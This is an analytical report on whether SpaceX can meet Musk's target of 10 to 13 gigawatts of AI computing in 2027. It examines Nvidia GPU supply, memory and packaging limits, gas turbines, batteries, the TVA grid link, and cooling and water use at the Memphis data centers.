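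| GPU | Power per GPU (kW) | Added in a year at 200,000 a month (GW) | GPUs needed for 10 GW | Needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, low | 2.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 million | 417,000 |
| GB300, high | 2.3 | 5.5 | 4.3 million | 362,000 |
| Vera Rubin, power-saving | 2.9 | 7.0 | 3.4 million | 287,000 |
| Vera Rubin, high-performance | 3.5 | 8.4 | 2.9 million | 238,000 |
| Break-even | 4.2 | 10 | 2.4 million | 200,000 |

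The last row shows how much power each GPU would have to draw for Musk's two promises to be consistent. At 4.2 kilowatts per GPU, a rack and its share of the other equipment would need 300 kilowatts, well above the estimates for Vera Rubin.

Installing only Vera Rubin GPUs all year is also the best case. If SpaceX installs GB300s through March and only Vera Rubin after that, 200,000 GPUs a month would add 6.4 to 7.7 gigawatts over the year.

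The promised pace of 200,000 GPUs a month fits Musk's August target much better. Starting from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026, SpaceX would reach roughly 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027 with GB300s alone, or between 10 and 11.4 with Vera Rubin alone. Either total is "closer to 10" than to 5, as he forecast in August, but short of the 13 gigawatts SpaceX would have if it added 10. When Musk raised the target in October, he did not raise the monthly number enough to match. Probably 200,000 a month was SpaceX's pace in late 2026 and he expects it to speed up, though he did not say by how much.

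Because the target is in gigawatts, chips that use more power make it easier to reach. If the estimates for the two modes are right, running Vera Rubin racks in the high-performance mode would add about a fifth to SpaceX's capacity with the same number of GPUs. Customers would get more computing, but probably less than a fifth more, since chips usually become less efficient as they draw more power.

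### The estimate of two million Rubin GPUs

The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, published after the August call, assumes that SpaceX goes from 1.4 gigawatts in June to close to 10 at the end of 2027, and that all the added capacity is Vera Rubin. It doesn't give the power per GPU. Exactly two million GPUs would have to use 4.3 kilowatts each to account for the added 8.6 gigawatts, so "over two million" is a cautious lower limit. At 2.9 to 3.5 kilowatts each, SpaceX would need 2.5 to 3 million.

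The assumption about Vera Rubin is now out of date, because SpaceX is filling its 2026 buildings with GB300s. If SpaceX ends 2026 with 3 gigawatts, it would need only 7 more to reach the August target of 10 in total, which would take 2 to 2.4 million Rubin GPUs. The Decoder's number would therefore still be enough for that target. The October target would require about a million more GPUs.

### What SpaceX has ordered

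Public evidence of orders covers only a small part of this. The Decoder counted about 540,000 GPUs in the company's stock offering documents, including those the company still planned to install. By September, Musk's schedule for the end of 2026 had grown to 1.44 million GPUs, according to Morales.

Press reports have also described a $52 billion order for about 13,000 GB300 racks, involving Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles racks for Nvidia. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is 936,000 GPUs, or 1.9 to 2.2 gigawatts. If the order includes the 660,000 GB300s due at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026, about 276,000 GPUs, or roughly 0.6 gigawatts, would be left for 2027. If the whole order is for 2027, it would cover about a fifth of the 10 gigawatts. By comparison, 10 gigawatts of Vera Rubin would fill 40,000 to 48,000 racks.

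A larger order is likely. SemiAnalysis heard in June that suppliers were discussing one for 5 to 10 gigawatts, and 10 gigawatts would cover the whole plan. But suppliers can discuss an order for months before anyone signs it, and the amount may change.

Musk's own evidence is SpaceX's relationship with Nvidia. In August, he told investors that SpaceX had decided to build only on Nvidia's chips because he considered Vera Rubin the best AI computer. According to SpaceX's transcript, he described an understanding with Nvidia for "a very significant percent of their GPUs next year." He named no percentage, and the understanding may be much looser than a purchase contract. Nvidia also remains free to sell to everyone else, although SpaceX has promised to buy only from Nvidia.

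Its competitors have spread their orders more widely. For Anthropic, The Decoder lists up to 5 gigawatts of capacity with Amazon's chips and about 3.5 gigawatts with Google's TPUs. OpenAI has announced at least 10 gigawatts from Nvidia, 6 from AMD (Nvidia's main rival in GPUs) and about 2 from Amazon. If Nvidia falls behind, these companies can shift some work to other chips, but SpaceX would have to wait. The TeraFab chip factory would come too late to help. On the October call, SpaceX said it expected to make chips there in volume in 2028, Cape Fear Advisors reported.

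Nvidia still has good reasons to favor SpaceX. The company uses only Nvidia's chips, which strengthens Nvidia's position against Google and Amazon. SpaceX also gets GPUs running quickly, so it can buy the next batch sooner, and Nvidia may help finance the purchases.

### How much of Nvidia's output that would take

Nvidia does not publish how many GPUs it will make in 2027, so any estimate of SpaceX's share is rough. One approach uses a forecast from October 2025, when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he expected the company to ship 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs through the end of 2026, including 6 million already shipped. Huang counted each of the two large chips inside a GPU package as a GPU, while Musk, like most buyers, counts the whole package as one. By Musk's count, the remaining 14 million would be 7 million GPUs over about five quarters, or 5.6 million a year.

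The 2.9 to 3.4 million Rubin GPUs that SpaceX needs for 10 gigawatts would be 52 to 61 percent of that. If Nvidia doubled its output in 2027, SpaceX would need 26 to 30 percent of it.

Cape Fear Advisors compared dollars instead of GPUs and arrived at a similar range. The chips SpaceX would have to buy in 2027 would cost the equivalent of 29 to 58 percent of Nvidia's annualized revenue in the autumn of 2026, while Nvidia's largest direct customer accounted for 16 percent. Nvidia's revenue will probably be higher in 2027. If it grew by half, SpaceX's share would fall to 19 to 39 percent. Many of Nvidia's direct customers are manufacturers that build servers and sell them on, so the 16 percent may include GPUs that ended up with several different owners.

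Even the lower estimates would be extraordinary for one company, especially one that was a small buyer three years ago. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI also buy from Nvidia. OpenAI's 10 gigawatts alone match SpaceX's plan for 2027, though OpenAI will receive them over several years.

For SpaceX to meet its target, "a very significant percent" would have to mean at least a quarter of Nvidia's output, unless that output more than doubles. Nvidia could sell SpaceX that much, but it would then have less for longtime customers, who could respond by moving more of their business to TPUs, Trainium or AMD.

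### Memory

Nvidia designs its GPUs but relies on other companies to make them, so their output limits how many it can sell. In August, Musk said the "limiting factor currently is memory," according to SpaceX's transcript. He estimated that memory output was growing by about 20 percent a year while demand was growing by 200 percent or more.

If supply and demand started out equal, after a year at those rates supply would be 1.2 times as large and demand 3 times as large, so buyers would want two and a half times as much memory as suppliers could sell. In practice, prices would rise until some buyers gave up. Musk was making this point to explain why he thought SpaceX could keep charging high prices for its computing, after JPMorgan's analyst asked whether it could. He had an interest in stressing the shortage, and he gave no source for the percentages.

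High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is the most important kind of memory for AI. Ordinary memory supplies numbers much more slowly than a GPU can multiply them, so a GPU that relied on it would be idle most of the time. HBM is faster because its chips are stacked, connected by thousands of tiny vertical wires, and placed right beside the GPU. Only three companies make it in large quantities: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

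HBM output can grow faster than total memory output because these companies can convert production lines that make memory for phones and PCs. But a converted line makes fewer gigabytes, since Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. New factories take years to build, so most of the extra HBM for 2027 has to come from lines that already exist or are nearly finished.

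SpaceX's plan would add a lot to the demand for HBM. A GB300 and a Rubin GPU each carry 288 gigabytes of it. Ten gigawatts of GB300s would need about 1.4 billion gigabytes, and 10 gigawatts of Vera Rubin would need 0.8 to 1 billion because it would contain fewer GPUs. SpaceX is on course to install about a million GPUs in 2026 and would need around three million Rubins in 2027, so its demand for HBM would roughly triple, which matches the 200 percent growth Musk described. If HBM output grew by only 20 percent, SpaceX's share would have to grow to two and a half times its size, leaving a smaller share for other buyers.

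This does not necessarily contradict Musk's October remark that infrastructure held back AI more than chips did. Memory can be scarce across the industry while a favored customer still gets all the GPUs it can plug in. The shortage may also have eased in the intervening months. But the October remark applies to SpaceX's own plan only if Nvidia delivers what Musk says the two companies have agreed on.

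### Packaging

Packaging joins the memory to the GPU. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's GPU chips, places two of these chips and eight stacks of HBM on a base with extremely fine wiring, which carries data between them far faster than a circuit board could. The process, called CoWoS, needs special equipment and clean rooms. TSMC has been expanding it for years but has not caught up with demand.

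A shortage of memory or packaging capacity holds up the whole GPU, since a finished chip can't be used until it is packaged with memory. If one part fails after assembly, the manufacturer may have to throw away the good parts in the same package.

Buying chips from another designer would not necessarily help SpaceX avoid these limits. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs all use HBM, and TSMC makes and packages most of them too. Nvidia is also the largest buyer of HBM and advanced packaging, which helps it reserve capacity ahead of smaller rivals.

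### Vera Rubin's schedule

Nvidia said in January 2026 that Vera Rubin systems would reach customers in the second half of the year, but SpaceX does not plan to use them until 2027. Its first large milestone is a training cluster of 440,000 Rubin GPUs, which Musk wants to finish by the end of June, according to 金融界. The cluster would draw 1.3 to 1.5 gigawatts.

At 200,000 GPUs a month, SpaceX would install 1.2 million in the first half of 2027. If 440,000 of them were Rubins and the rest GB300s, they would add 2.8 to 3.3 gigawatts. SpaceX would then need 320,000 to 410,000 Rubins a month in the second half to add the remaining gigawatts, about 7. It could lower that number by getting more Rubins before July, but Nvidia will be making fewer of them in those months than later in the year, and every large customer will want the first ones.

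New GPU generations often start late. In 2024, a design flaw in Nvidia's Blackwell chips reduced the share that worked, and Nvidia had to correct the design before it could produce them in volume. Some customers' first racks of 72 GPUs then overheated and leaked. Vera Rubin uses a similar rack, so its assemblers have had more practice, but the GPU, the CPU and the type of HBM are all new.

If Vera Rubin is late, SpaceX could install more GB300s instead, provided Nvidia is still making enough of them. Replacing 200,000 Rubins a month with the same number of GB300s would reduce the capacity added each month by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 gigawatts. Making up the difference with more GB300s would require extra HBM and packaging, which are in the shortest supply.

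TSMC would probably have to start making a GPU by about the middle of 2027 for it to be running on December 31. The chips take TSMC several months to make, and packaging, testing, rack assembly and installation each add weeks.

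## Where the electricity would come from

SpaceX would need 15.6 gigawatts of electricity to run 13 gigawatts of computing, with a fifth added for cooling and losses. That is almost half the record demand of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that serves Tennessee and parts of six other states, which reached 34.6 gigawatts in January 2024, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). So far SpaceX has generated most of its electricity itself, in gas turbines near its data centers, and it would probably have to do the same for most of the new capacity.

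### Why a grid connection takes years

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match almost exactly at every moment, or equipment starts to disconnect to prevent damage. So before a utility connects a very large customer, its engineers study what would happen if, say, a major line failed on the hottest afternoon of the year. If they find a weak point, somebody has to build a new line, substation or power plant before the customer can connect.

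The number of requests makes getting a grid connection much slower. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel estimated in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (2025) that US utilities and grid operators had received requests for roughly a terawatt of new demand, more than the whole country uses at its busiest hour. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers often apply to several utilities for one data center and build wherever they get an answer first. In mid-2024, the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 gigawatts, 68 percent of which had no land secured. Engineers still have to study all these requests, and each change to the network can make earlier studies obsolete. In Texas, developers were asking for tens of gigawatts a month at the end of 2025, but had received approval for just over one gigawatt in the previous year.

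New power plants also face a wait, typically about five years from the request to the start of operation. In August, TVA had 4.1 gigawatts of its own new capacity under construction and expected its region to need another 11 to 32 gigawatts by 2040 (TVA, 2026). DiGangi (2026) reported in *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* that one of TVA's planned gas plants, with 1.5 gigawatts of capacity, is due by 2032. Ten gigawatts of computing would need about 12 gigawatts of supply, so SpaceX wants to find about as much power in one year as TVA's lower forecast adds over 14 years.

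### Generating electricity on site

A data center with its own power plant can start without waiting for a grid connection. In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air, burning natural gas heats it, and the hot exhaust spins blades that drive a generator. The turbines xAI brought to Colossus 1 produce about 16 megawatts each and fit on ordinary long-haul trucks, so workers could set them up in weeks. xAI avoided the manufacturers' waiting lists by renting the turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which already had a fleet. It also rented 34 truck-mounted gas engines, which work like very large car engines.

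Permanent turbines stand on foundations and are often larger. The table lists the main options, as Pandey and colleagues described them at the end of 2025. Lead time is the wait after placing an order.

| Equipment | Size of one unit (MW) | Cost per GW | Lead time | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | 30 to 60 | $1.7 billion to $2 billion | 18 to 36 months; smaller ones from 12 | 2 to 4 weeks |
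| Industrial gas turbines | 5 to 50 | $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion | 12 to 36 months; less if used | Weeks for small ones |
| Large gas engines | 7 to 20 | $1.7 billion to $2 billion | 15 to 24 months | Up to 10 months |
| Small gas engines | 3 to 5 | $1.7 billion to $2 billion | 15 to 24 months | Weeks if truck-mounted |
| Large plant with gas and steam turbines | Hundreds | – | Several years | About 2 years |

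A plant without a grid connection also has to provide its own backup, because turbines need maintenance, sometimes fail, and lose output in hot weather, when the air is thinner. The US grid has delivered power 99.93 percent of the time over the past decade, which works out to about six hours of outage a year. To come close to that, SpaceX has to keep some turbines running below full output and others switched off in reserve. Backup is cheaper with small turbines. Four spares add a tenth to the size of a 40-turbine plant, while one spare adds a fifth to a plant of five large turbines.

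Small turbines also waste more fuel. They turn roughly 35 percent of the energy in the gas into electricity, while the best large plants reach over 60 percent by using the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. At a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, the fuel to generate one gigawatt for a year would cost about $340 million with small turbines and $200 million with a large plant.

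On-site gas is an expensive way to make electricity, but SpaceX can justify the expense if it gets data centers open sooner. An extra $140 million a year for fuel would be a good reason for an ordinary utility to build the efficient plant. SpaceX would recover a year of that extra spending by opening the data center four days earlier, because its customers pay about $15 billion a year for a gigawatt, at the $15 per watt that Cape Fear Advisors estimated. The turbines themselves add $1.5 billion to $2 billion per gigawatt, or 3 to 4 percent of what SemiAnalysis expects the whole data center to cost.

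### The Southaven plant

In mid-2025, xAI acquired a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. Power lines connect it to Colossus 2, about a kilometer away across the state line. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that the plant had seven 35-megawatt turbines operating by September 2025. They counted 27 turbines totaling about 495 megawatts in February 2026, and 69 totaling more than 1.2 gigawatts in July.

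Solaris was the main early supplier. Of the 1,700 megawatts on its order book in 2025, 1,140 were for xAI. About 240 of those were at Colossus 1, and a joint venture was to own the other 900. Solaris holds 50.1 percent of the venture and xAI holds 49.9 percent, so xAI partly owns the equipment it rents. Solaris expected to have over 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. Southaven alone passed that amount in July 2026, counting all turbines on site, whether or not they were running. Either Solaris delivered early or SpaceX found other suppliers, and probably both, since Solaris was already leasing equipment from third parties to speed up delivery.

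A satellite image can show that a turbine has arrived but not necessarily that it is running. Epoch AI estimated in mid-June that the power equipment could support about 900 megawatts of computers. If the plant was already near its July size, each gigawatt of computing needed about 1.3 gigawatts of turbines. That matches the expected allowance of a fifth for cooling and losses plus about a tenth for spares.

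In July, SpaceX agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove the plant's temporary turbines by July 2027, according to Strebig. In August, the company was building a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant, Nashville Scene reported. Its state air permit covers 41 turbines with that combined output.

The permanent plant seems likely to replace the existing power more than add to it. Its 41 turbines would total 1.2 gigawatts, or an average of 29 megawatts each, while the 42 turbines that SpaceX added between February and July average only about 17 megawatts, close to the size of truck-mounted turbines. SpaceX therefore seems to be replacing many small turbines with fewer large ones, and the plant could end up with no more capacity than it had in July 2026.

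The deadline also falls in the middle of the year SpaceX wants to add 10 gigawatts. If the permanent turbines are late, SpaceX will have to ask for more time or switch off some of its GPUs. If they are early, they could run alongside the truck-mounted turbines for a few months. The truck-mounted turbines can then move to another site, which Knuhtsen and colleagues mention as part of SpaceX's plan. Moving them lets a new site start quickly but doesn't increase the company's total supply.

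### What the batteries do

AI training is an unusually difficult load for a power plant. The GPUs pause together whenever they combine results or save their progress, and a fault can stop them all at once. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes how power demand can therefore go from full to nearly idle and back in fractions of a second.

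Turbines can't adjust their output fast enough to match such changes. Industrial turbines take about 20 minutes to go from cold to full output, and those adapted from jet engines take 5 to 10. Even a running turbine needs seconds to adjust its fuel. If the load disappears in the meantime, the turbine speeds up, and its safety system may shut it down. A battery can switch between charging and discharging almost instantly, so it absorbs the surplus when the GPUs pause and returns it when they resume. This keeps the load on the turbines nearly constant, which also lets them run at the output where they burn fuel most efficiently.

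SpaceX is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2, with more to follow, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, who think it could soon be the largest such installation in the world. If the whole Southaven plant stopped, fully charged batteries could replace its 1.2 gigawatts for about five hours:

5.9 GWh ÷ 1.2 GW ≈ 4.9 hours

The batteries can do so only if they can also release energy fast enough to supply 1.2 gigawatts. At Colossus 1, Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 119 Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, with a combined output of roughly 120 megawatts, or about one megawatt each. A Megapack stores about 3.9 megawatt-hours, so storing 5.9 gigawatt-hours would take about 1,500 of them, and their output of around 1.5 gigawatts would be enough. Newer Megapacks store more, so fewer may be needed. A satellite image from July showed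 720 Megapacks, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*, so SpaceX appears to be roughly doubling the installation.

Smoothing the GPUs' demand requires only a tiny part of this battery capacity. If a 1.2-gigawatt cluster went idle for ten seconds, the batteries would have to absorb 3.3 megawatt-hours, less than a single Megapack can hold. The other 1,500 or so Megapacks must be there mostly for longer gaps. They can cover for a failed turbine until a spare starts, and they can let Colossus 2 draw less from the grid for a few hours when other customers' demand is high. But batteries only store energy, so they can't make up for a permanent shortage of supply.

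### The Tennessee Valley Authority connection

In a November 29 post, Musk said a 500-kilovolt connection to TVA's grid would provide Colossus 2 with "almost a gigawatt of additional power." Lines of that voltage carry power across whole regions. A day later, Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that Colossus 2 was officially connected, and that TVA did not expect any effect on rates or power supply in Memphis.

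The one-gigawatt figure comes from Musk. Voltgrid News found that TVA had not given a figure as of November 29. TVA's own record of the approval is a line in its August 20 press release, which lists a "Load Greater than 100 megawatts" without naming the customer. The Memphis Commercial Appeal identified the customer as a SpaceX affiliate. New loads above 100 megawatts need the board's consent, so the phrase probably describes the type of decision, and the amount approved could be well over 100 megawatts.

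The known conditions put most of the cost on SpaceX:

- SpaceX builds the transmission lines and transformers that the connection needs.
- It buys directly from TVA instead of from Memphis's city utility.
- It pays TVA's new rate for data centers above 5 megawatts, on average about 10 percent more than they paid before. The increase took effect on October 1 and TVA will phase it in over three years, according to Smoky Mountain News' *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026).

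TVA has not disclosed the terms of the contract, so there may be other conditions. When it agreed to supply Colossus 1 in 2024, it required xAI to use less power at times of peak demand. A similar condition for Colossus 2 would help explain why SpaceX wants five hours of batteries. Almost a gigawatt is about 3 percent of TVA's record demand, set in 2024, and TVA would find it much easier to supply if SpaceX could do without it on the coldest mornings.

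TVA's role has grown a lot since August 2025, when the head of the city utility thought TVA might not supply much power to xAI, according to Hardiman's *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI*. Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power* reports that a year later the company asked TVA to supply Colossus 2 directly. The connection came only about three months after the board's approval, whereas grid connections often take years. But the parties had been discussing TVA power for at least a year, and SpaceX did the construction itself. The case suggests that a grid connection can be quick where the utility has power to spare, but TVA could hardly make ten such connections in 2027.

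The link may add to the turbines or replace them, depending on the date. Voltgrid News expects it to operate alongside the Southaven plant, and Musk's word "additional" suggests the same. But xAI removed most of its turbines at Colossus 1 after the grid connection there grew to 300 megawatts. Aerial photos had shown 35 turbines at the peak, and Cleanview found 12 left, with about 198 megawatts of capacity. The temporary turbines at Southaven have to be removed by July 2027 in any case, and the permanent plant and the grid would then supply about 2.2 gigawatts together.

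That would not be enough for everything SpaceX plans at Colossus 2. The 1.21 million GPUs due there by the end of 2026 would need about 2.4 gigawatts, or 2.9 with cooling and losses. Actual demand will be somewhat lower because some GPUs will always be idle or under repair, and SpaceX may have added turbines since July. Still, even with the TVA link, the company's best-supplied site seems to have no surplus power for a new one.

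### Gas for the turbines

The country has enough gas for the plan. To supply 15.6 gigawatts around the clock with small turbines, SpaceX would burn about 3.5 billion cubic feet a day, roughly 3 percent of US production. Getting the gas to each site is harder. A plant the size of Southaven's needs almost 0.3 billion cubic feet a day, so it has to be near a large pipeline with spare capacity. If other customers have reserved that capacity, the pipeline company must add compressors or lay new pipe, which can take longer than building the data center.

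An old power plant is a good site partly because it usually already has a pipeline connection. South Texas is also promising because the Valley Crossing pipeline, which ends near Brownsville, can carry 2.6 billion cubic feet of gas a day. All the turbines and fuel cells SpaceX has proposed for Starbase would use about a third of that. However, the pipeline mainly serves customers in Mexico, and it is unclear how much gas they would leave.

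Gas supply can also fail when the grid does. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, wells and processing plants froze, and many gas power plants ran short of fuel. Batteries that last five hours would not keep a data center running through a shortage of several days.

### How much power is missing

In their November count, Knuhtsen and colleagues found over 8 gigawatts of power for over 9 gigawatts of data centers, an apparent shortfall of about one gigawatt. The real gap is probably larger, because the sites also need spare turbines. And if the 9 gigawatts are critical IT power, the usual measure in SemiAnalysis's database, they exclude cooling and power losses.

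| Computing (GW) | Supply needed with cooling and losses (GW) | With a tenth more for spares (GW) | Missing, if SpaceX has 8 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, the sites SemiAnalysis identified | 10.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 to 3.9 |
| 10, Musk's total in August | 12.0 | 13.2 | 4.0 to 5.2 |
| 13, Musk's total in October | 15.6 | 17.2 | 7.6 to 9.2 |

If all 8 gigawatts of supply are working by the end of 2027, they could run 6 to 7 gigawatts of computing, about half of the October target.

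Public sources account for only part of the 8 gigawatts, as this list shows.

| Source | Capacity (GW) | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Southaven gas plant | 1.2 | Running, with permanent turbines under construction |
| TVA link to Colossus 2 | Almost 1, according to Musk | Connected |
| Colossus 1, grid and turbines | 0.5 | Running |
| Large turbines from Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean manufacturer | 1.9 | Ordered in 2025 |
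| Gas turbines at Starbase | 0.75 | Approved, no construction date |
| Fuel cells at Starbase | 4.3 | Permit requested, no confirmed contract |

The list comes to a little over 5 gigawatts without the fuel cells and 9.6 gigawatts with them. Of the capacity other than fuel cells, less than 3 gigawatts is connected. SemiAnalysis's figure falls between the two totals, so it probably includes some of the fuel cells or some orders that outsiders can't see.

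The Doosan order reported by Pandey and colleagues would consist of about five very large turbines. Each would be far more efficient than truck-mounted turbines, especially with a steam turbine added, but such a plant normally takes about two years to build. SpaceX could run the gas turbines alone at first and add the steam turbines later.

SpaceX could still meet its target despite a shortfall a year ahead, because it has found power for a site during construction before. Ontiveros and colleagues saw cooling equipment but no turbines or substation in an August 2025 satellite image of Colossus 2. The turbines were across the state line, and the first GPUs were running by October. But xAI had to find only a few hundred megawatts for that site. The missing supply for 2027 is more than 20 times as large, and turbines have become much harder to get.

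### What SpaceX can still order in time

Based on lead times from Pandey and colleagues, SpaceX would have had to order most jet-derived turbines by June 2026 to have them by the end of 2027. It would have had to order the slowest ones by the end of 2024 and gas engines by about September 2026. Only the smallest new turbines, which take 12 months, could still arrive in time if SpaceX ordered them in December 2026. These lead times are a year old and were rising then, so the real deadlines may be earlier.

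Turbine makers can't increase production just by adding shifts, because few factories can make the blades. The blades have to survive extreme heat and speed, so manufacturers grow each one as a single crystal of a nickel alloy. The alloys also contain rare metals, and China restricts exports of one of them, yttrium.

SpaceX is competing for this equipment with almost every other builder of AI data centers. In October 2025, OpenAI and Oracle ordered 2.3 gigawatts of on-site gas generation for one plant in Texas, the largest such order up to then. Adding 10 gigawatts of computing would take more than five plants of that size. SemiAnalysis expects US data centers with on-site power to exceed 40 gigawatts by 2028. SpaceX would need more than a quarter of that amount in one year.

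**Gas engines** come from more manufacturers than turbines do, because makers of diesel backup generators can build them too. They also need fewer exotic metals and tolerate heat and dust better, but a large plant needs many of them. Pandey and colleagues calculated that a 2-gigawatt plant would need 500 engines of 5 megawatts, each due for minor service every 2,000 hours. At that ratio, SpaceX would need 3,000 engines for 12 gigawatts, and mechanics would have to service about 36 a day.

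**Fuel cells** need less gas than small turbines, and workers can install them in weeks. SpaceX's 4.3-gigawatt proposal for Starbase could close much of the gap if Bloom Energy can supply the cells. Bloom said in 2025 that it would be able to make 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026. Unless Bloom has expanded since, supplying Starbase would take its entire output for more than two years.

**Solar panels with batteries** need no turbines or pipelines, but they take far more equipment and land. Even in a sunny place, panels average about a quarter of their rated output. Supplying one gigawatt around the clock would take around 4 gigawatts of panels, at least 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night, and more than 20,000 acres. Twelve gigawatts would take more panels than the country usually installs in a year. The 100-megawatt solar project that Cleanview describes at Colossus 1 would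 supply an average of about 25 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 GPUs. Solar could save some fuel in 2027, but SpaceX can't base the plan on it.

Most of the grid power will also come later. SpaceX says it would pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for the proposed Colossus 3 campus in Arizona, according to Voltgrid News. If that covered all 6 gigawatts it has requested, the connection would cost less than half as much per gigawatt as turbines. But a utility is very unlikely to finish work on that scale within a year of the county's vote.

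That leaves equipment that already exists or is about to leave the factory: rental fleets, used turbines, and orders by developers whose sites are behind schedule. SpaceX can afford to outbid nearly anyone for these. Paying twice the usual price for the 7.6 gigawatts it lacks would add $11 billion to $15 billion, about what one gigawatt of its computing earns in a year. The difficulty is finding enough owners willing to sell.

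## Cooling, water and electrical equipment

Nearly all the electricity a GPU uses becomes heat, so 10 gigawatts of computing needs about 10 gigawatts of cooling, plus a little more for heat from the pumps and power supplies. SpaceX also needs transformers and switchgear to deliver electricity to the racks at the right voltage. All this equipment is much simpler than a GPU, but a data center can't run without it.

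### From the chip to the outside air

In an AI rack, a metal plate with fine channels sits on each GPU, and liquid flowing through the channels picks up the chip's heat. Pumps send the warm liquid to a heat exchanger, where the heat passes through thin metal walls into a second loop of water. The two liquids never mix, which keeps dirt out of the fine channels. The second loop runs outdoors, where one of four kinds of equipment passes the heat to the air.

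| Equipment | How it works | Electricity | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry cooler | Fans blow outside air over pipes, as in a car radiator | Low | Almost none |
| Adiabatic cooler | A dry cooler that sprays mist into the incoming air on hot days | Low | Some, in hot weather |
| Evaporative tower | Part of the water evaporates and carries the heat away | Low | High |
| Air-cooled chiller | A compressor pumps heat from cool liquid into hotter air, as in a refrigerator | High | Almost none |

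A dry cooler can't cool the liquid below the air temperature, so it is of little use on a hot afternoon if the chips need cool liquid. A chiller works in almost any weather, but typically uses one watt of electricity for every three to five watts of heat it removes. Cooling one gigawatt of computing with chillers alone would take 200 to 330 megawatts. The chillers would need the most electricity on the hottest days, when gas turbines produce the least.

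Warmer coolant avoids much of this trade-off. If the chips can run on water at 45 degrees Celsius, a dry cooler can supply it even when the outside air is in the high thirties. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that Vera Rubin could use water that warm and that data centers would not need chillers for it. SpaceX might still want some chillers or mist for the hottest days, and for older racks, which cool some parts with air.

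More efficient cooling would also reduce the number of turbines SpaceX has to find. If cooling and losses added 15 percent instead of 20 percent to the computers' electricity use, 13 gigawatts of computing would need 0.65 gigawatts less power, about half the output of the Southaven plant.

### How much water evaporation takes

Evaporating a kilogram of warm water takes about 2.4 million joules, and one gigawatt is a billion joules per second. To remove one gigawatt of heat by evaporation alone, a data center would need:

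1,000,000,000 J/s ÷ 2,400,000 J/kg ≈ 417 kg of water per second

417 kg/s × 86,400 s ≈ 36,000,000 kg, or 36,000 cubic meters a day

That is 9.5 million gallons, about as much as 115,000 Americans use at home. The operator also has to drain and replace some of the remaining water, because evaporation leaves behind minerals that would clog the equipment.

SpaceX uses far less than this in Memphis. The Daily Memphian's *What a year's worth of xAI power bills tell us* (2025) found that Colossus 1's water use peaked at about 381,000 gallons a day in August 2025. At full load, its computers produce about 340 megawatts of heat. Removing all of it by evaporation would take 3.2 million gallons of water a day. Unless many of the GPUs were idle, most of the heat must have left without evaporating water.

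Water use has since risen. Protect Our Aquifer, a local advocacy group, said that Colossus 1 used 812,502 gallons a day in March 2026, according to the Memphis Flyer. That is more than twice the previous summer's peak, even though cooling should need less water in March. The GPUs may have been busier, or the total may include water used for something other than routine cooling.

*From Tokens to Burgers* (Bontigui and Patel, 2026) estimates average water use for Colossus 2 at 0.9 million gallons a day with 400 megawatts of computing, including a small allowance for the water used to make the chips. It assumes that the adiabatic coolers spray mist 30 percent of the time and that evaporation removes 70 percent of the heat while they do, or about a fifth of the heat over a year. On a summer day hot enough for the coolers to spray mist around the clock, the same assumptions give about 3 million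 gallons.

This fits the company's request to the city utility for up to 3.7 million gallons of water a day for the two complexes, reported in *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* (Wittenberg and Willson, 2026). Evaporating all of that water would remove only about 0.4 gigawatts of heat, so SpaceX would have to use dry cooling for most of the heat at Memphis.

At Bontigui and Patel's rate, 13 gigawatts would use roughly 30 million gallons of water a day on average. SpaceX could use much less with dry coolers and warmer coolant, so a water shortage need not stop the plan, but it could rule out some sites or force SpaceX to use more electricity at others.

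### The wastewater recycling plant

Memphis gets all its drinking water from an underground aquifer beneath a layer of clay. According to Wittenberg and Willson, scientists know of six gaps in the clay and suspect another 36. Heavy pumping near a gap can draw polluted shallow water down into the aquifer.

City officials therefore asked xAI to build a plant that would clean municipal wastewater for cooling. The company broke ground in October 2025 and expected to finish in the fall of 2026, but stopped work in April. Musk said the company needed to finish Colossus 2 first. The head of the city utility suggested another reason, saying the utility had estimated from the start that the plant would cost $200 million, while xAI hoped to build it for $80 million.

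The company has no legal duty to finish the plant and little financial reason to. It pays $0.19 per 100 gallons of city water, according to Protect Our Aquifer. At that rate, the full 3.7 million gallons a day would cost about $2.6 million a year, so an $80 million plant would take about 31 years to pay for itself in saved water bills. Selling recycled water to other industrial users could shorten that.

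According to Wastewater Digest, xAI promised in June 2026 to resume construction of the wastewater-treatment plant by the first quarter of 2027, but it needed a new design team first. On November 20, The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume* reported that city officials expected work to restart in January. If the remaining work takes about as long as the company first planned for the whole project, the plant will open around the end of 2027.

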